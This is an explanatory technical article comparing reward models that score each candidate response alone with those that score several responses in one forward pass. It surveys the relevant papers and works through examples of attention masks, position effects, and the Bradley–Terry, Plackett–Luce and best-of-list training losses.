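# Listwise reward models: scoring several candidate responses in one forward pass compared with scoring each alone

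## Reward models and the two ways to score a set of answers

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a language model's answer and returns one number, its score for the answer. A higher score should mean an answer that people would like better. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, call it a text regressor. Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, gets a score for each one, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. This takes far more scores than people can give by hand. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to continue stories in a positive tone, they got good results from 5,000 human judgments by using a reward model to score the 2 million continuations generated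 during training.

The usual reward model scores one answer at a time. Given eight answers to the same prompt, it runs eight times, and no answer can affect another's score. A newer design puts all eight answers into one sequence and scores each one in a single run. Comparing the two designs takes some care because researchers who switch from one to the other often change the training loss as well, and both changes are called "listwise".

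### How people supply the preferences

Developers mostly ask people to compare answers because grading each one works badly. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that judges struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and their tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

In the simplest form of comparison, a judge reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. Ziegler and colleagues instead asked judges to pick the best of four, to get more use out of each reading of the prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked for full rankings of between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons (9 × 8 / 2), though these are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues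 shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in one training example fixed the problem.

The judgments are noisy, whatever their form. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. On four-way choices, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed among themselves about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A reward model's accuracy therefore has to be judged against how often people agree. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, which is close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another.

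### From text to a number

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network passes them through a stack of layers. One run over the whole sequence is called a forward pass. It produces a hidden state for each token, which is a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. In an ordinary language model, a final layer uses the hidden states to predict the next token.

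To make a reward model, developers replace that final layer with a score head, a small network that maps a hidden state to a single number. The simplest is a linear head, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. Ziegler and colleagues' model had 774 million parameters and hidden states of 1,280 numbers, so a linear head for it needs only 1,280 weights, plus perhaps a constant.

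The model produces a hidden state for every token. By default, the head uses the one at the last token, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Tokens draw information from one another through attention, which is causal in most current language models, meaning that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Therefore, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and the whole answer.

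The same rule applies when several answers share a sequence. If answer B follows answer A, B's hidden states can depend on A, but A's cannot depend on B. The prompt comes before both, so its hidden states are the same whatever answers follow.

### Scoring each answer alone

Pointwise scoring means that each score comes from the prompt and one response, in a forward pass of its own. Write the score as $r(x, y)$, with $x$ the prompt and $y$ the response. This is standard practice, and the standard way to train such a model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first response:

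$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model gives one answer a 2 and the other a 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge would pick the first answer 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the judge's actual choice. If the judge picked the first answer, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the judge picked the second, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores harder and in the opposite direction.

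The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss. The absolute level of a score therefore means little by itself, and developers fix it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1.

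Although training compares two answers, the network processes them separately. It runs once on the chosen answer and once on the rejected one, and the comparison is made afterwards by subtracting one score from the other. As *GRAM* (2025), a paper on reward models that generalize across tasks, points out, the result is a function that can score a single response even though its training signal came from pairs. A developer can therefore score an answer, store the number, and later compare it with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

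### Two jobs that call for a comparison

The convenience matters less in the two settings where reward models most often face a whole set of answers to one prompt.

In best-of-N selection, a language model samples N answers, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. *LRHP* (2024), a paper on learning representations of human preferences, describes this as a way to bring a model's output closer to what people want by reordering candidates, without further training the model that wrote them. The selection depends only on which answer scores highest, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it.

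The other is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training models on mathematics. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network (a critic, or value function) to predict how much reward to expect, so that the training algorithm can tell a good result from a merely ordinary one. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of N answers to the same prompt and measures each answer's reward against the rest of the group:

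$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, and every token in the answer gets the same value. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that removing the critic cuts memory use by roughly half.

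If four answers have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation gives near-ties the same spread as large differences. So if the reward model's small differences are mostly noise, GRPO will train on that noise as strongly as it would on large differences in reward. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator, which *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative policy loss, explains as protection against dividing by zero or something close to it, but a tiny constant does little for the near-ties in this example.

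Both jobs use only comparisons within a set, which raises the question of whether the reward model should take the whole set as input.

### Input and loss are separate choices

A developer who wants to use whole sets of answers can change the network's input, its training loss, or both.

The input can be pointwise, as above, or joint. In joint scoring, all the candidates are in one sequence and can influence one another's scores. The loss can be pairwise, like Bradley–Terry, or listwise, computed over the scores of the whole set. These choices are independent, and published systems exist for all four combinations.

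Ouyang and colleagues combined pointwise input with a pairwise loss. Their labelers ranked up to nine answers, but the network ran once per answer, and the loss split the ranking into pairs. As early as 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a listwise loss but also ran the network on each answer separately. A softmax turned the four scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss rewarded a high probability for the answer the judge had marked as best.

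The PairRanker module in *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) picks the best of the answers that several language models give to the same prompt. It instead joins the prompt and two candidates into one sequence, so that attention can pick up the differences between them, and it trains on one pair at a time. Its pairwise loss is a sigmoid classification loss on the two scores rather than Bradley–Terry. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts all N candidates into one sequence and trains with a listwise loss, the cross-entropy over the N scores.

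| | Pairwise loss | Listwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Pointwise input** (one answer per forward pass) | Ouyang and colleagues: rankings of four to nine answers, broken into pairs | Ziegler and colleagues: softmax over four separately computed scores |
| **Joint input** (several answers in one forward pass) | Jiang and colleagues: two answers in one sequence, one pair at a time | Yang and colleagues: N answers in one sequence, cross-entropy over N scores |

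An experiment that compares the top-left cell of this table with the bottom-right cell changes two things at once, so a gain could come from either.

"Listwise" and "pointwise" can each describe either a model's training loss or its input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "listwise reward models" for models that learn from full rankings through a Plackett–Luce loss, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) does the same, though the score in its formula depends only on the query and one response, so the input is pointwise. In *RewardAnything* (2025), "listwise scoring" describes the input and means that a single call to the model covers all the candidates. Jiang and colleagues use "list-wise ranking objective" for scoring each candidate individually, the approach they argue against. *Foundations of Large Language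 Models* (2025) uses "pointwise" for a loss, regression on human ratings. The reliable way to classify a model is by the inputs to its score function. Whatever the model is called, it scores each answer alone if the function is $r(x, y_i)$ and jointly if the function also takes the other candidates.

Generative judges, which write their verdicts as text, already take multiple answers as joint input. The usual judging prompt, which Lambert reproduces from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, contains two answers and an instruction to choose the better one. But these judges generate their verdicts token by token, which is slow. A newer approach gives the whole set of answers to a model with a score head, which scores them in a single quick pass.

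A joint pass also processes the prompt once instead of N times, which can save a lot of computation when the prompt includes a long video. This saving doesn't require the candidates to interact. Under causal attention, the prompt's hidden states don't depend on what follows, so software can compute them once and reuse them to score N answers separately.

### What joint reading might add, and its price

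Jiang and colleagues give the clearest argument for reading answers together. Modern language models mostly write decent answers, so the candidates tend to be close in quality, and short ones may differ by only a few important words. Even people find it hard to judge such answers without seeing them side by side. A network that reads each answer alone has to score it precisely enough that the difference between two scores is correct, whereas one that reads them together could compare them directly. This argument is plausible, and it matters most for the near-ties that GRPO magnifies, but only experiments can show whether trained networks actually use the extra input this way.

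The drawback of joint scoring is that each score depends on the other candidates and their order. Replacing one weak candidate may change the scores of the others. Jiang and colleagues found that even with two answers, reversing the order could change the verdict, and they shuffled the order during training to reduce this problem. What does a reward model gain from processing the candidates together, once the loss and the shared prompt have been accounted for, and is that gain worth giving up scores that don't depend on the other candidates?

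## How one forward pass produces a score for every candidate

A joint scorer can compare two answers only if the hidden state used to score one contains information about the other. Whether it does depends on how developers arrange the sequence and where they read each score. The design in *You Only Judge Once* is the easiest to follow because it changes so little. Yang and colleagues gave a language model with a score head a longer input and read several scores from it instead of one.

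### From N responses to N scores

The sequence begins with the prompt, which may include an image or a video. The responses follow one after another, with a separator token between neighbours:

$$s = [x;\ y_1;\ \mathrm{sep};\ y_2;\ \mathrm{sep};\ \dots;\ y_N]$$

The separator between responses is a special token with its own ID in the model's vocabulary, so software can find the boundaries by searching for that ID. A blank line would be less reliable because a response might contain one.

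The network runs once over the whole sequence. For each response, Yang and colleagues keep the hidden state at its last token, just before the next separator. For the last response, this is the final token of the sequence. A two-layer score head then turns that hidden state, $h_i$, into a score:

$$r_i = w_2^\top\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 h_i + b_1) + b_2$$

Most of the experiments used Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, whose hidden states have 2,560 entries. The head's first layer computes 1,024 weighted sums of those entries. The SiLU function multiplies each sum $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones towards zero. The second layer combines the results into a single number. The head has about 2.6 million parameters.

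The head scores each response's hidden state separately, using the same weights, so it cannot compare responses. If the scores reflect a comparison, it happened earlier, in the attention layers, where tokens in one response can attend to tokens in another. Training encourages such comparisons only indirectly, through a loss that rewards a high score for the best response relative to the rest.

### What each score can draw on

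Take a short prompt with three candidate answers, and count every word and punctuation mark as one token:

| Part of the sequence | Positions | Score taken at | Text the score can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: "What is the capital of Australia?" | 1–7 | | |
| Candidate A: "It is Sydney." | 8–11 | 11 | Prompt and A |
| Separator | 12 | | |
| Candidate B: "It is Canberra." | 13–16 | 16 | Prompt, A and B |
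| Separator | 17 | | |
| Candidate C: "Canberra, not Sydney." | 18–22 | 22 | Prompt, A, B and C |

Under causal attention, nothing after position 11 can affect A's score, so the same network would give A the same score if it ran on the prompt and A alone. A's score is therefore pointwise even in a joint pass. B's score can reflect the disagreement between "Sydney" and "Canberra", and C's score can reflect both earlier answers.

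With only two candidates, a sufficiently capable network could express any preference between them despite this lopsidedness. Only the difference between the scores matters, and by position 16 the network has all the information it needs to place B's score above or below A's.

A third candidate, C, placed after A and B can score above, between or below them, but it can't change which of the two is ahead. Suppose C were a careful explanation that exposed a mistake in A. The network could give C a high score, but A's score would stay the same. If C came first, the explanation could affect the scores of both A and B. Yang and colleagues credit their design with "direct comparative reasoning", and the network can compare every pair of candidates, but only the later candidate's score can reflect the comparison.

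The responses within each training sample were shuffled to keep the network from favouring particular positions. If a dataset always listed the preferred response first, a network could lower its loss by giving the first position a high score regardless of the response's content. Shuffling removes that shortcut and trains the network to score responses in every position. It doesn't guarantee that a response will get the same score in every position, because the text the network can use to compute that score still changes with the order.

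### The backbones and the training data

The team applied the design to two 4-billion-parameter backbones, Molmo2-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. For Molmo2-4B, they froze the part that processes images and adapted the language model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices. They used a rank of 64, so correcting a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix requires learning about 328,000 numbers instead of 6.6 million.

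Training went through the data three times, in batches of 64 samples. Each sequence could have up to 24,576 tokens, including the prompt, any image or video, and all the candidates, so a long video left less room for responses.

The team drew 436,000 samples from ten existing preference datasets, which together contain 881,000. They weighted each dataset by the square root of its size so that the largest would not dominate, and added extra samples for tasks with little coverage, such as reasoning and safety. Nearly half of the final samples are text only.

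About 153,000 of the samples (35.1%) have more than two responses. VLFeedback supplies four responses per prompt, Nectar supplies seven, and LLaVA-Critic supplies between two and 13. The remaining 64.9% of the samples are pairs, so for most of its training the network had at most one other response to compare with the one it was scoring. Almost a third of the longer lists come from Nectar, which contains only text. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy with at most four candidates and describe the behaviour with larger sets as unexplored.

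### How much the details of the design matter

To choose among versions of the design, Yang and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B on a subset of 73,000 samples and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. One set of tests varied the hidden state that represents a response. Using the last token gave 64.8%, and mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all the response's tokens, gave 64.6%. Three ways of combining the first and last tokens gave between 62.7% and 63.4%. It makes sense that the first token adds nothing useful, since its hidden state can't depend on the rest of the response.

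Another set of tests varied the score head. The two-layer head with SiLU again gave 64.8%, while a plain linear head gave 64.0%. With other activation functions, the two-layer head ranged from 60.5% (Tanh) to 64.0% (ReLU).

The published results have no error bars, and the SiLU head's lead depends on a single benchmark. On MR²Bench-Image, it scored 52.5%, while the heads with ReLU, GeLU and SeLU scored between 42.5% and 47.1%. That benchmark has 240 questions, so at an accuracy near one half, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about three percentage points. Over the other five benchmarks, SiLU averages 67.2%, behind GeLU at 67.9% and both ReLU and SeLU at 67.4%. The team also chose SiLU using the benchmarks on which it reported its main results, which tends to favour the winner slightly. Tanh does look worse than the rest, but the differences among the other four are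 too small to rank them.

Yang and colleagues point out that *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already arrived at the same head, after testing score heads on a pointwise model with 7 billion parameters. On VL-RewardBench, a test of paired answers about images, that model scored 75.6% with a two-layer SiLU head and 70.3% with a linear one. On the same benchmark, however, the joint model scored 62.1% with the SiLU head and 62.0% with the linear one, so it didn't show the same large gain.

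The *BaseReward* results also give a rough idea of how much such scores vary even between equivalent heads. A two-layer head with no nonlinear function between the layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, because two weighted sums in a row amount to one. Yet it scored 71.0%, 0.7 points above the linear head, and the two heads differed by 2.9 points on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, another test of image-related answers. A joint scorer with a linear head would probably do about as well as the published one.

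Yang and colleagues also varied the loss and again found small differences. None of their design tests blocked attention between candidates while keeping the joint sequence and the loss, which would be necessary to measure the effect of comparing candidates.

### Pairs, permutations and written verdicts

Other designs also put several candidates into one input but extract something different from the model. The oldest of those considered here is PairRanker, which Jiang and colleagues applied to the answers of 11 language models. It places a marker token before the prompt and before each of two candidates, then uses the hidden state at each marker to represent the text that follows. This works because PairRanker is built on an encoder, a type of network in which a token's hidden state can depend on later text as well as earlier text.

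PairRanker's head combines the prompt's hidden state with one candidate's and outputs a number for each of several automatic quality measures, such as BERTScore, which compares a candidate with a reference answer. The average of those numbers is the candidate's score within that pair. Subtracting candidate $j$'s score from candidate $i$'s gives $s_{ij}$, the model's confidence that $i$ beats $j$ when $i$ is placed first.

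A full ranking of 11 answers takes 110 passes, one for each ordered pair. Jiang and colleagues got their best results by computing, for each answer,

$$S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (s_{ij} - s_{ji})$$

This sum cancels a simple kind of position bias. Suppose the model's true preference for $i$ over $j$ is $d$, but it adds a fixed bonus $b$ to whichever answer comes first. Then $s_{ij} = d + b$ and $s_{ji} = -d + b$, so $s_{ij} - s_{ji} = 2d$. A single pass over a long sequence produces no reversed-order score to subtract. Jiang and colleagues also proposed a method that needs fewer comparisons. It keeps a current winner and compares it with each remaining answer in turn, which takes 10 comparisons for 11 answers.

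The Ranking Reward Model in *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) orders candidates without scoring them. A language model takes a list of answers, and a classification head is trained to pick the correct ordering, with each possible ordering as a separate class. If the head uses the hidden state at the end of the sequence, as is usual with a causal backbone, its choice can depend on every candidate, so a later answer can change the order of two earlier ones.

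Ranking many answers at once is difficult because the number of possible orderings grows quickly. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, eight in 40,320 and 16 in about 21 trillion. Niu and colleagues therefore rank four at a time. For reinforcement learning with groups of eight, they split each group in half and rank the halves separately, so answers from different halves never appear in the same input. To choose the best of 16, they rank four groups of four and then rank the four winners.

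A ranking also omits how far apart the answers are, so a narrow gap and a wide one produce the same class. Much of what this model learns comes from a pointwise scorer. In the training data, correct answers always rank above incorrect ones, and an ordinary reward model's scores usually decide the order among equally correct answers. Niu and colleagues used a stronger language model only when those scores put wrong answers above right ones.

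*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score head with written output for machine translation. Its 7-billion-parameter Group Relative Reward Model is trained to take in a source sentence with two to four translations and write a comparison, a ranking and a score for each translation, in that order. Because the scores come after all the candidates and the analysis, each score can draw on every candidate, even under causal attention. Like other generative judges, the model is slower than one with a score head.

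The model first learned to imitate rankings from Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 18,800 Chinese–English examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for the share of pairs it ordered correctly (ties included) and for score gaps that matched those in Gemini's annotations. The reward was zero if the written scores contradicted the written ranking.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues give an example of how seeing a rival response can help a model score candidates. A Chinese sign offers all dishes at a "seven-five discount", meaning that customers pay 75% of the price. One translation says "75% off" and the other "25% off". When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judged them separately, it gave both 10 out of 10. When it judged them together, it gave the incorrect "75% off" a 1 and the correct "25% off" a 10. Each translation is fluent and plausible alone, and the contradiction between the numbers appears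 only when both are present. The team chose this case to illustrate its argument, so it doesn't show how often comparison helps.

COMET-poly, a translation metric used as a baseline in the same paper, falls between pointwise and fully joint scoring. It uses other candidates as context but scores only the first candidate in its input, so scoring a whole set still takes one pass per candidate.

### Using the rival only during training

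*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) presents a reward model meant to gain some of the benefit of comparing responses while keeping pointwise scores. The model scores each response in its own pass, both in training and in use, but during training it also learns to imitate a teacher model that takes in both responses together.

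The method works on attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other. The network computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the weight from one token to another depends on how well the first token's query matches the second's key. The table of these weights is called an attention map. The teacher processes the chosen and rejected responses in one sequence, each with its prompt, so its map has four blocks, one for attention within each prompt-response pair and two for attention between the pairs.

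The reward model processes the responses separately, so it has no attention weights between them. Zang calculates what those weights would have been from the two responses' query and key vectors, and adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss for differences between the calculated attention map and the teacher's. The penalty also covers attention from earlier to later tokens within a response, which causal attention rules out. Each training step takes about 5% longer. After training, the teacher is no longer needed, and scoring takes the same amount of computation as before.

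Zang tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. On two other benchmarks, which have six categories in total, its average accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 64.8% for a standard Bradley–Terry model. He then used both reward models to train language models with PPO and had GPT-4o compare the answers. The new method won 60.7% of the helpfulness comparisons and 65.6% of the harmlessness comparisons, excluding ties. Of all the helpfulness comparisons, it won 37%, tied 39% and lost 24%.

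Most of the gain came from the part of the penalty that covers attention within a single response and its prompt. When Zang removed that part, the average win rate on dialogue fell by 8.3 percentage points, to a little under 55%. Removing the part that links the two responses lowered it by 2.4 points. The same removals lowered accuracy on one of the two benchmarks by 1.5 and 0.6 points, respectively.

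These results suggest that a pointwise model can improve a good deal by making better use of the text it already has. They are weaker evidence about joint scoring, because imitating a map of attention to a competing response isn't the same as having that response in the input. The teacher was also a small model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, with no training on which answers people prefer.

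### The parallel in document search

Search engines also have to rank candidates. A fast first stage narrows billions of items to a few hundred, and a slower model, the reranker, orders them. The standard accurate reranker is a cross-encoder, which processes the query together with one item and scores that item. It corresponds to a pointwise reward model, with the query as the prompt.

Search researchers also adopted listwise losses before they began scoring items together. Paliwal, Saini and colleagues (2024) note in *CROSS-JEM* that earlier rerankers trained on whole lists but scored each item alone. Their model uses a listwise loss and scores all the items for a query in one pass.

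An example from Paliwal and colleagues shows why the alternatives can matter even when every item is relevant. For a query about the foods of Oaxaca, in Mexico, a pointwise reranker placed "mexican cuisine" among its top five. The joint model's top five were all about Oaxaca, including "oaxacan cuisine". The general phrase is a reasonable match only when nothing more specific is available. On two public datasets, Paliwal and colleagues report an improvement of at least 3% over the best earlier models in mean reciprocal rank, a measure of how near the top the first relevant item appears. They also introduced a new loss, which may account for some of the improvement.

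CROSS-JEM keeps its input short by processing each distinct token only once, then pools the hidden states to score the items. This saves space because the items are brief phrases, such as the keywords that advertisers bid on, and phrases retrieved for the same query overlap heavily. For example, "growth hormone", "human growth hormone" and "recombinant bovine growth hormone" contain nine words but only five different ones. The encoder attends in both directions, so every item has the context of the others.

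This can lose the order of words within an item. Paliwal and colleagues tested the effect by sorting each item's tokens alphabetically in an ordinary cross-encoder, and both accuracy and mean average precision stayed within 1% of the original. That loss is tolerable for advertising keywords, but a reward model for full answers couldn't discard word order, because the meaning of a paragraph depends on it.

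### Removing the effect of order

A joint reward model can keep the order of words within each answer while ignoring the order of the answers. Attention updates a token with a weighted sum over the tokens it draws on, and reordering the terms doesn't change the sum. Order instead comes from the position numbers attached to tokens and from the causal attention mask, which determines which tokens each token can draw on.

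Developers could make the mask symmetric between candidates. The prompt's tokens would attend only to the prompt, as they do now. Each candidate's tokens would attend to the prompt and to every candidate, regardless of position in the sequence. In the Australian example, A's score could then reflect B and C, and C could change how A and B rank relative to each other.

The mask alone would not hide the candidates' order, because the position numbers would still encode it. The numbering would also have to restart after the prompt for each candidate, so that A, B and C all began at position 8. But the second token of A and the second token of B would then have the same position, so attention from a later token in A could not reliably distinguish the one in its own answer from the one in B. A learned adjustment to the attention weights, with one value for "same candidate" and another for "different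 candidate", would fix this without reintroducing the order information.

With these changes, reordering the candidates would reorder the scores in the same way and do nothing else. For any reordering $\pi$,

$$r_i(x;\, y_{\pi(1)}, \dots, y_{\pi(N)}) = r_{\pi(i)}(x;\, y_1, \dots, y_N)$$

Mathematicians call this property permutation equivariance. Shuffling during training only encourages it, while a symmetric design guarantees it, apart from rounding errors.

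Guaranteeing order independence this way would require fine-tuning a causal backbone to handle access to later tokens and several texts that share the same position numbers, neither of which occurred in its pretraining. A less disruptive option is to process each candidate separately and then let the N final hidden states attend to one another in a small attention layer without position numbers. The scores would still be independent of order, but the network would compare summaries of the answers and could no longer match them word by word.

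A mask that blocks all attention between candidates would also remove the effect of order, provided that the position numbers restart for each candidate. The scores would again be pointwise, but computed in a single pass. This mask would be a useful control for Yang and colleagues' design, since it would remove only the comparison between candidates and the data, loss and head could stay the same.

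A symmetric mask removes the dependence on order but makes the scores depend more on which candidates are present. Replacing any one candidate can change the scores of all the others, not only those that come after it.

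## The training losses: best answer, full ranking and pairs

A training loss turns the scores for a list of answers and a human judgment about them into one number, which training minimizes. Each loss has the same formula whether the network scored the answers one at a time or in a joint pass. Losses differ in how much of the judgment they use.

Suppose a judge has ranked four answers from best to worst as A, B, C and D, and the model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. The order is already right, but the common losses would still change the scores in different ways. One would lower B's score, while another would raise it.

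### Rewarding the best answer

Yang and colleagues train their joint scorer with best-of-list cross-entropy, which uses only the identity of the best answer, $b$. The loss is the negative logarithm of that answer's softmax probability:

$$L_{\text{best}} = -\log \frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j}}$$

For the four answers, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.61, which add up to 12.36. A's probability is 7.39 / 12.36, or 0.60, and the others get 0.22, 0.13 and 0.05. The loss is $-\log 0.60$, about 0.51.

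With only two answers, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_b}$ gives

$$L_{\text{best}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_b - r_{\text{other}})}} = -\log \sigma(r_b - r_{\text{other}})$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, so one formula covers both pairs and longer lists.

To find how training moves each score, write the loss as $\log \sum_j e^{r_j} - r_b$ and differentiate with respect to $r_i$. The logarithm of the sum contributes $e^{r_i} / \sum_j e^{r_j}$, which is the softmax probability $p_i$. The other term contributes −1 for the best answer and nothing for the rest. So

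$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{best}}}{\partial r_i} = p_i - t_i$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for the best answer and 0 for every other. In the example, the gradient is (−0.40, 0.22, 0.13, 0.05). Training moves scores against the gradient, so it raises A and lowers the other three. As A's probability approaches 1, all four numbers shrink towards zero.

The loss pushes B down more than four times as hard as D, even though the judge ranked B above D. It doesn't depend on how the judge ordered those two, so the loss and the gradient would be exactly the same if the judge had ranked the answers A, D, C, B. Training on this list alone would even shrink the gap between B and D.

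Over many judgments, though, the losers' scores do matter. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) models a best-only label as a random draw, with each answer's chance of being chosen given by the softmax of its true reward. If many judges chose among the same four answers, B would win more often than D, and the average loss would be lowest when the model's probabilities matched those frequencies. This would determine every gap between scores, including those between answers that usually lose. In practice a list typically has a single label, so the network has to learn from similar answers to other prompts. It can still learn to score answers like B above answers like D, but only from cases where answers like B are chosen as best.

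### Learning from the full ranking

The Plackett–Luce loss treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best answer, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and so on. If $r_{(k)}$ is the score of the answer in place $k$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \log \frac{e^{r_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N} e^{r_{(j)}}}$$

The term for $k = 1$ is best-of-list cross-entropy, and each later term is the same loss on a shorter list. In the example, the model gives A a probability of 0.60 among all four, B a probability of 0.55 among the remaining three, and C a probability of 0.73 against D. The three terms are 0.51, 0.60 and 0.31, for a total of about 1.43. The model's probability for the judge's exact ranking is the product of the three probabilities, about 24%, compared with about 4% for a random guess among the 24 possible orders.

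The gradient is also a sum over the choices. B gets +0.22 from the choice it lost to A and −0.45 from the choice it won over C and D, for a total of −0.23. Plackett–Luce therefore raises B's score, whereas best-of-list cross-entropy lowers it.

Some of this extra information may be unreliable. The final term in the sum is a choice between the two worst answers, which may both be so poor that the judge's order is close to a guess, yet it counts as much as any other term. If the reward model will only be used to pick the best of N samples, learning to order the two worst answers is of little direct use. GRPO, by contrast, uses every score in the group, so the order of the lower-ranked answers affects what the language model learns.

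A ranking doesn't record how far apart the answers are. A judge who finds A barely better than B submits the same ranking as one who finds A far better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* credits Plackett–Luce with "capturing relative margins", but the model, like Bradley–Terry, can only infer the size of a gap from how consistently judges put one kind of answer above another.

A ranking loss can also train a model that scores each response separately. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, fits a linear Plackett–Luce model to rankings using features of each response alone.

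### Splitting the ranking into pairs

The alternative is to break the ranking into all its pairs and average the Bradley–Terry loss over them:

$$L_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} -\log \sigma\big(r_{(i)} - r_{(j)}\big)$$

The example has six pairs. Their losses range from 0.08 for A against D, with a score gap of 2.5, to 0.47 for B against C, with a gap of 0.5. The mean is about 0.26. Among pairs in the right order, those with the closest scores get the largest gradient, and pairs in the wrong order get a larger one still.

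| Loss | Value | Gradient for A, B, C, D | Value if the judge's order were A, D, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-list cross-entropy | 0.51 | −0.40, 0.22, 0.13, 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Plackett–Luce | 1.43 | −0.40, −0.23, 0.20, 0.44 | 3.59 |
| Mean over all pairs | 0.26 | −0.09, −0.05, 0.05, 0.09 | 0.76 |

The sizes in different rows aren't comparable, because Plackett–Luce adds up three terms while the pairwise loss averages six. The signs are more informative, and show that both losses raise B's score. Both would also penalise the scores heavily if the judge had ranked the losers in the reverse order.

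Ouyang and colleagues used the pairwise average for InstructGPT, with all the pairs from one prompt in a single training example. A ranking of nine answers then takes nine forward passes, one per answer, and a single update covers all 36 comparisons. Shuffling the pairs as separate examples, which led to overfitting, would take 72 forward passes and show the network each answer eight times per epoch. Both arrangements used the same pairwise formula, so the improvement came entirely from the grouping.

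Search engineers have their own names for these losses, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists several of them. ListMLE is the Plackett–Luce loss, and RankNet is the pairwise loss. ListNet compares the model's probabilities for which item is best with a set of target probabilities. It becomes best-of-list cross-entropy when one item has all the target probability. LambdaRank gives more weight to pairs whose order most affects a ranking measure.

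### Why comparisons leave the level open

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when both scores rise by the same constant $c$, so its average over all pairs doesn't change when every score rises by $c$. The listwise losses don't change either. In a softmax, each exponential becomes $e^{r_i + c} = e^c e^{r_i}$, and the factor $e^c$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. Every term of Plackett–Luce is a softmax, so the same cancellation applies.

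This also explains why the gradients in each row of the table add up to zero, apart from rounding. The losses push scores apart or together but never push the whole list up or down. Yang and colleagues' score head ends by adding a constant, $b_2$, to every score. The gradient for $b_2$ is the sum of the gradients for the scores, which is zero. They start $b_2$ at zero and use no weight decay, so in exact arithmetic it would stay at zero throughout training, whatever the data.

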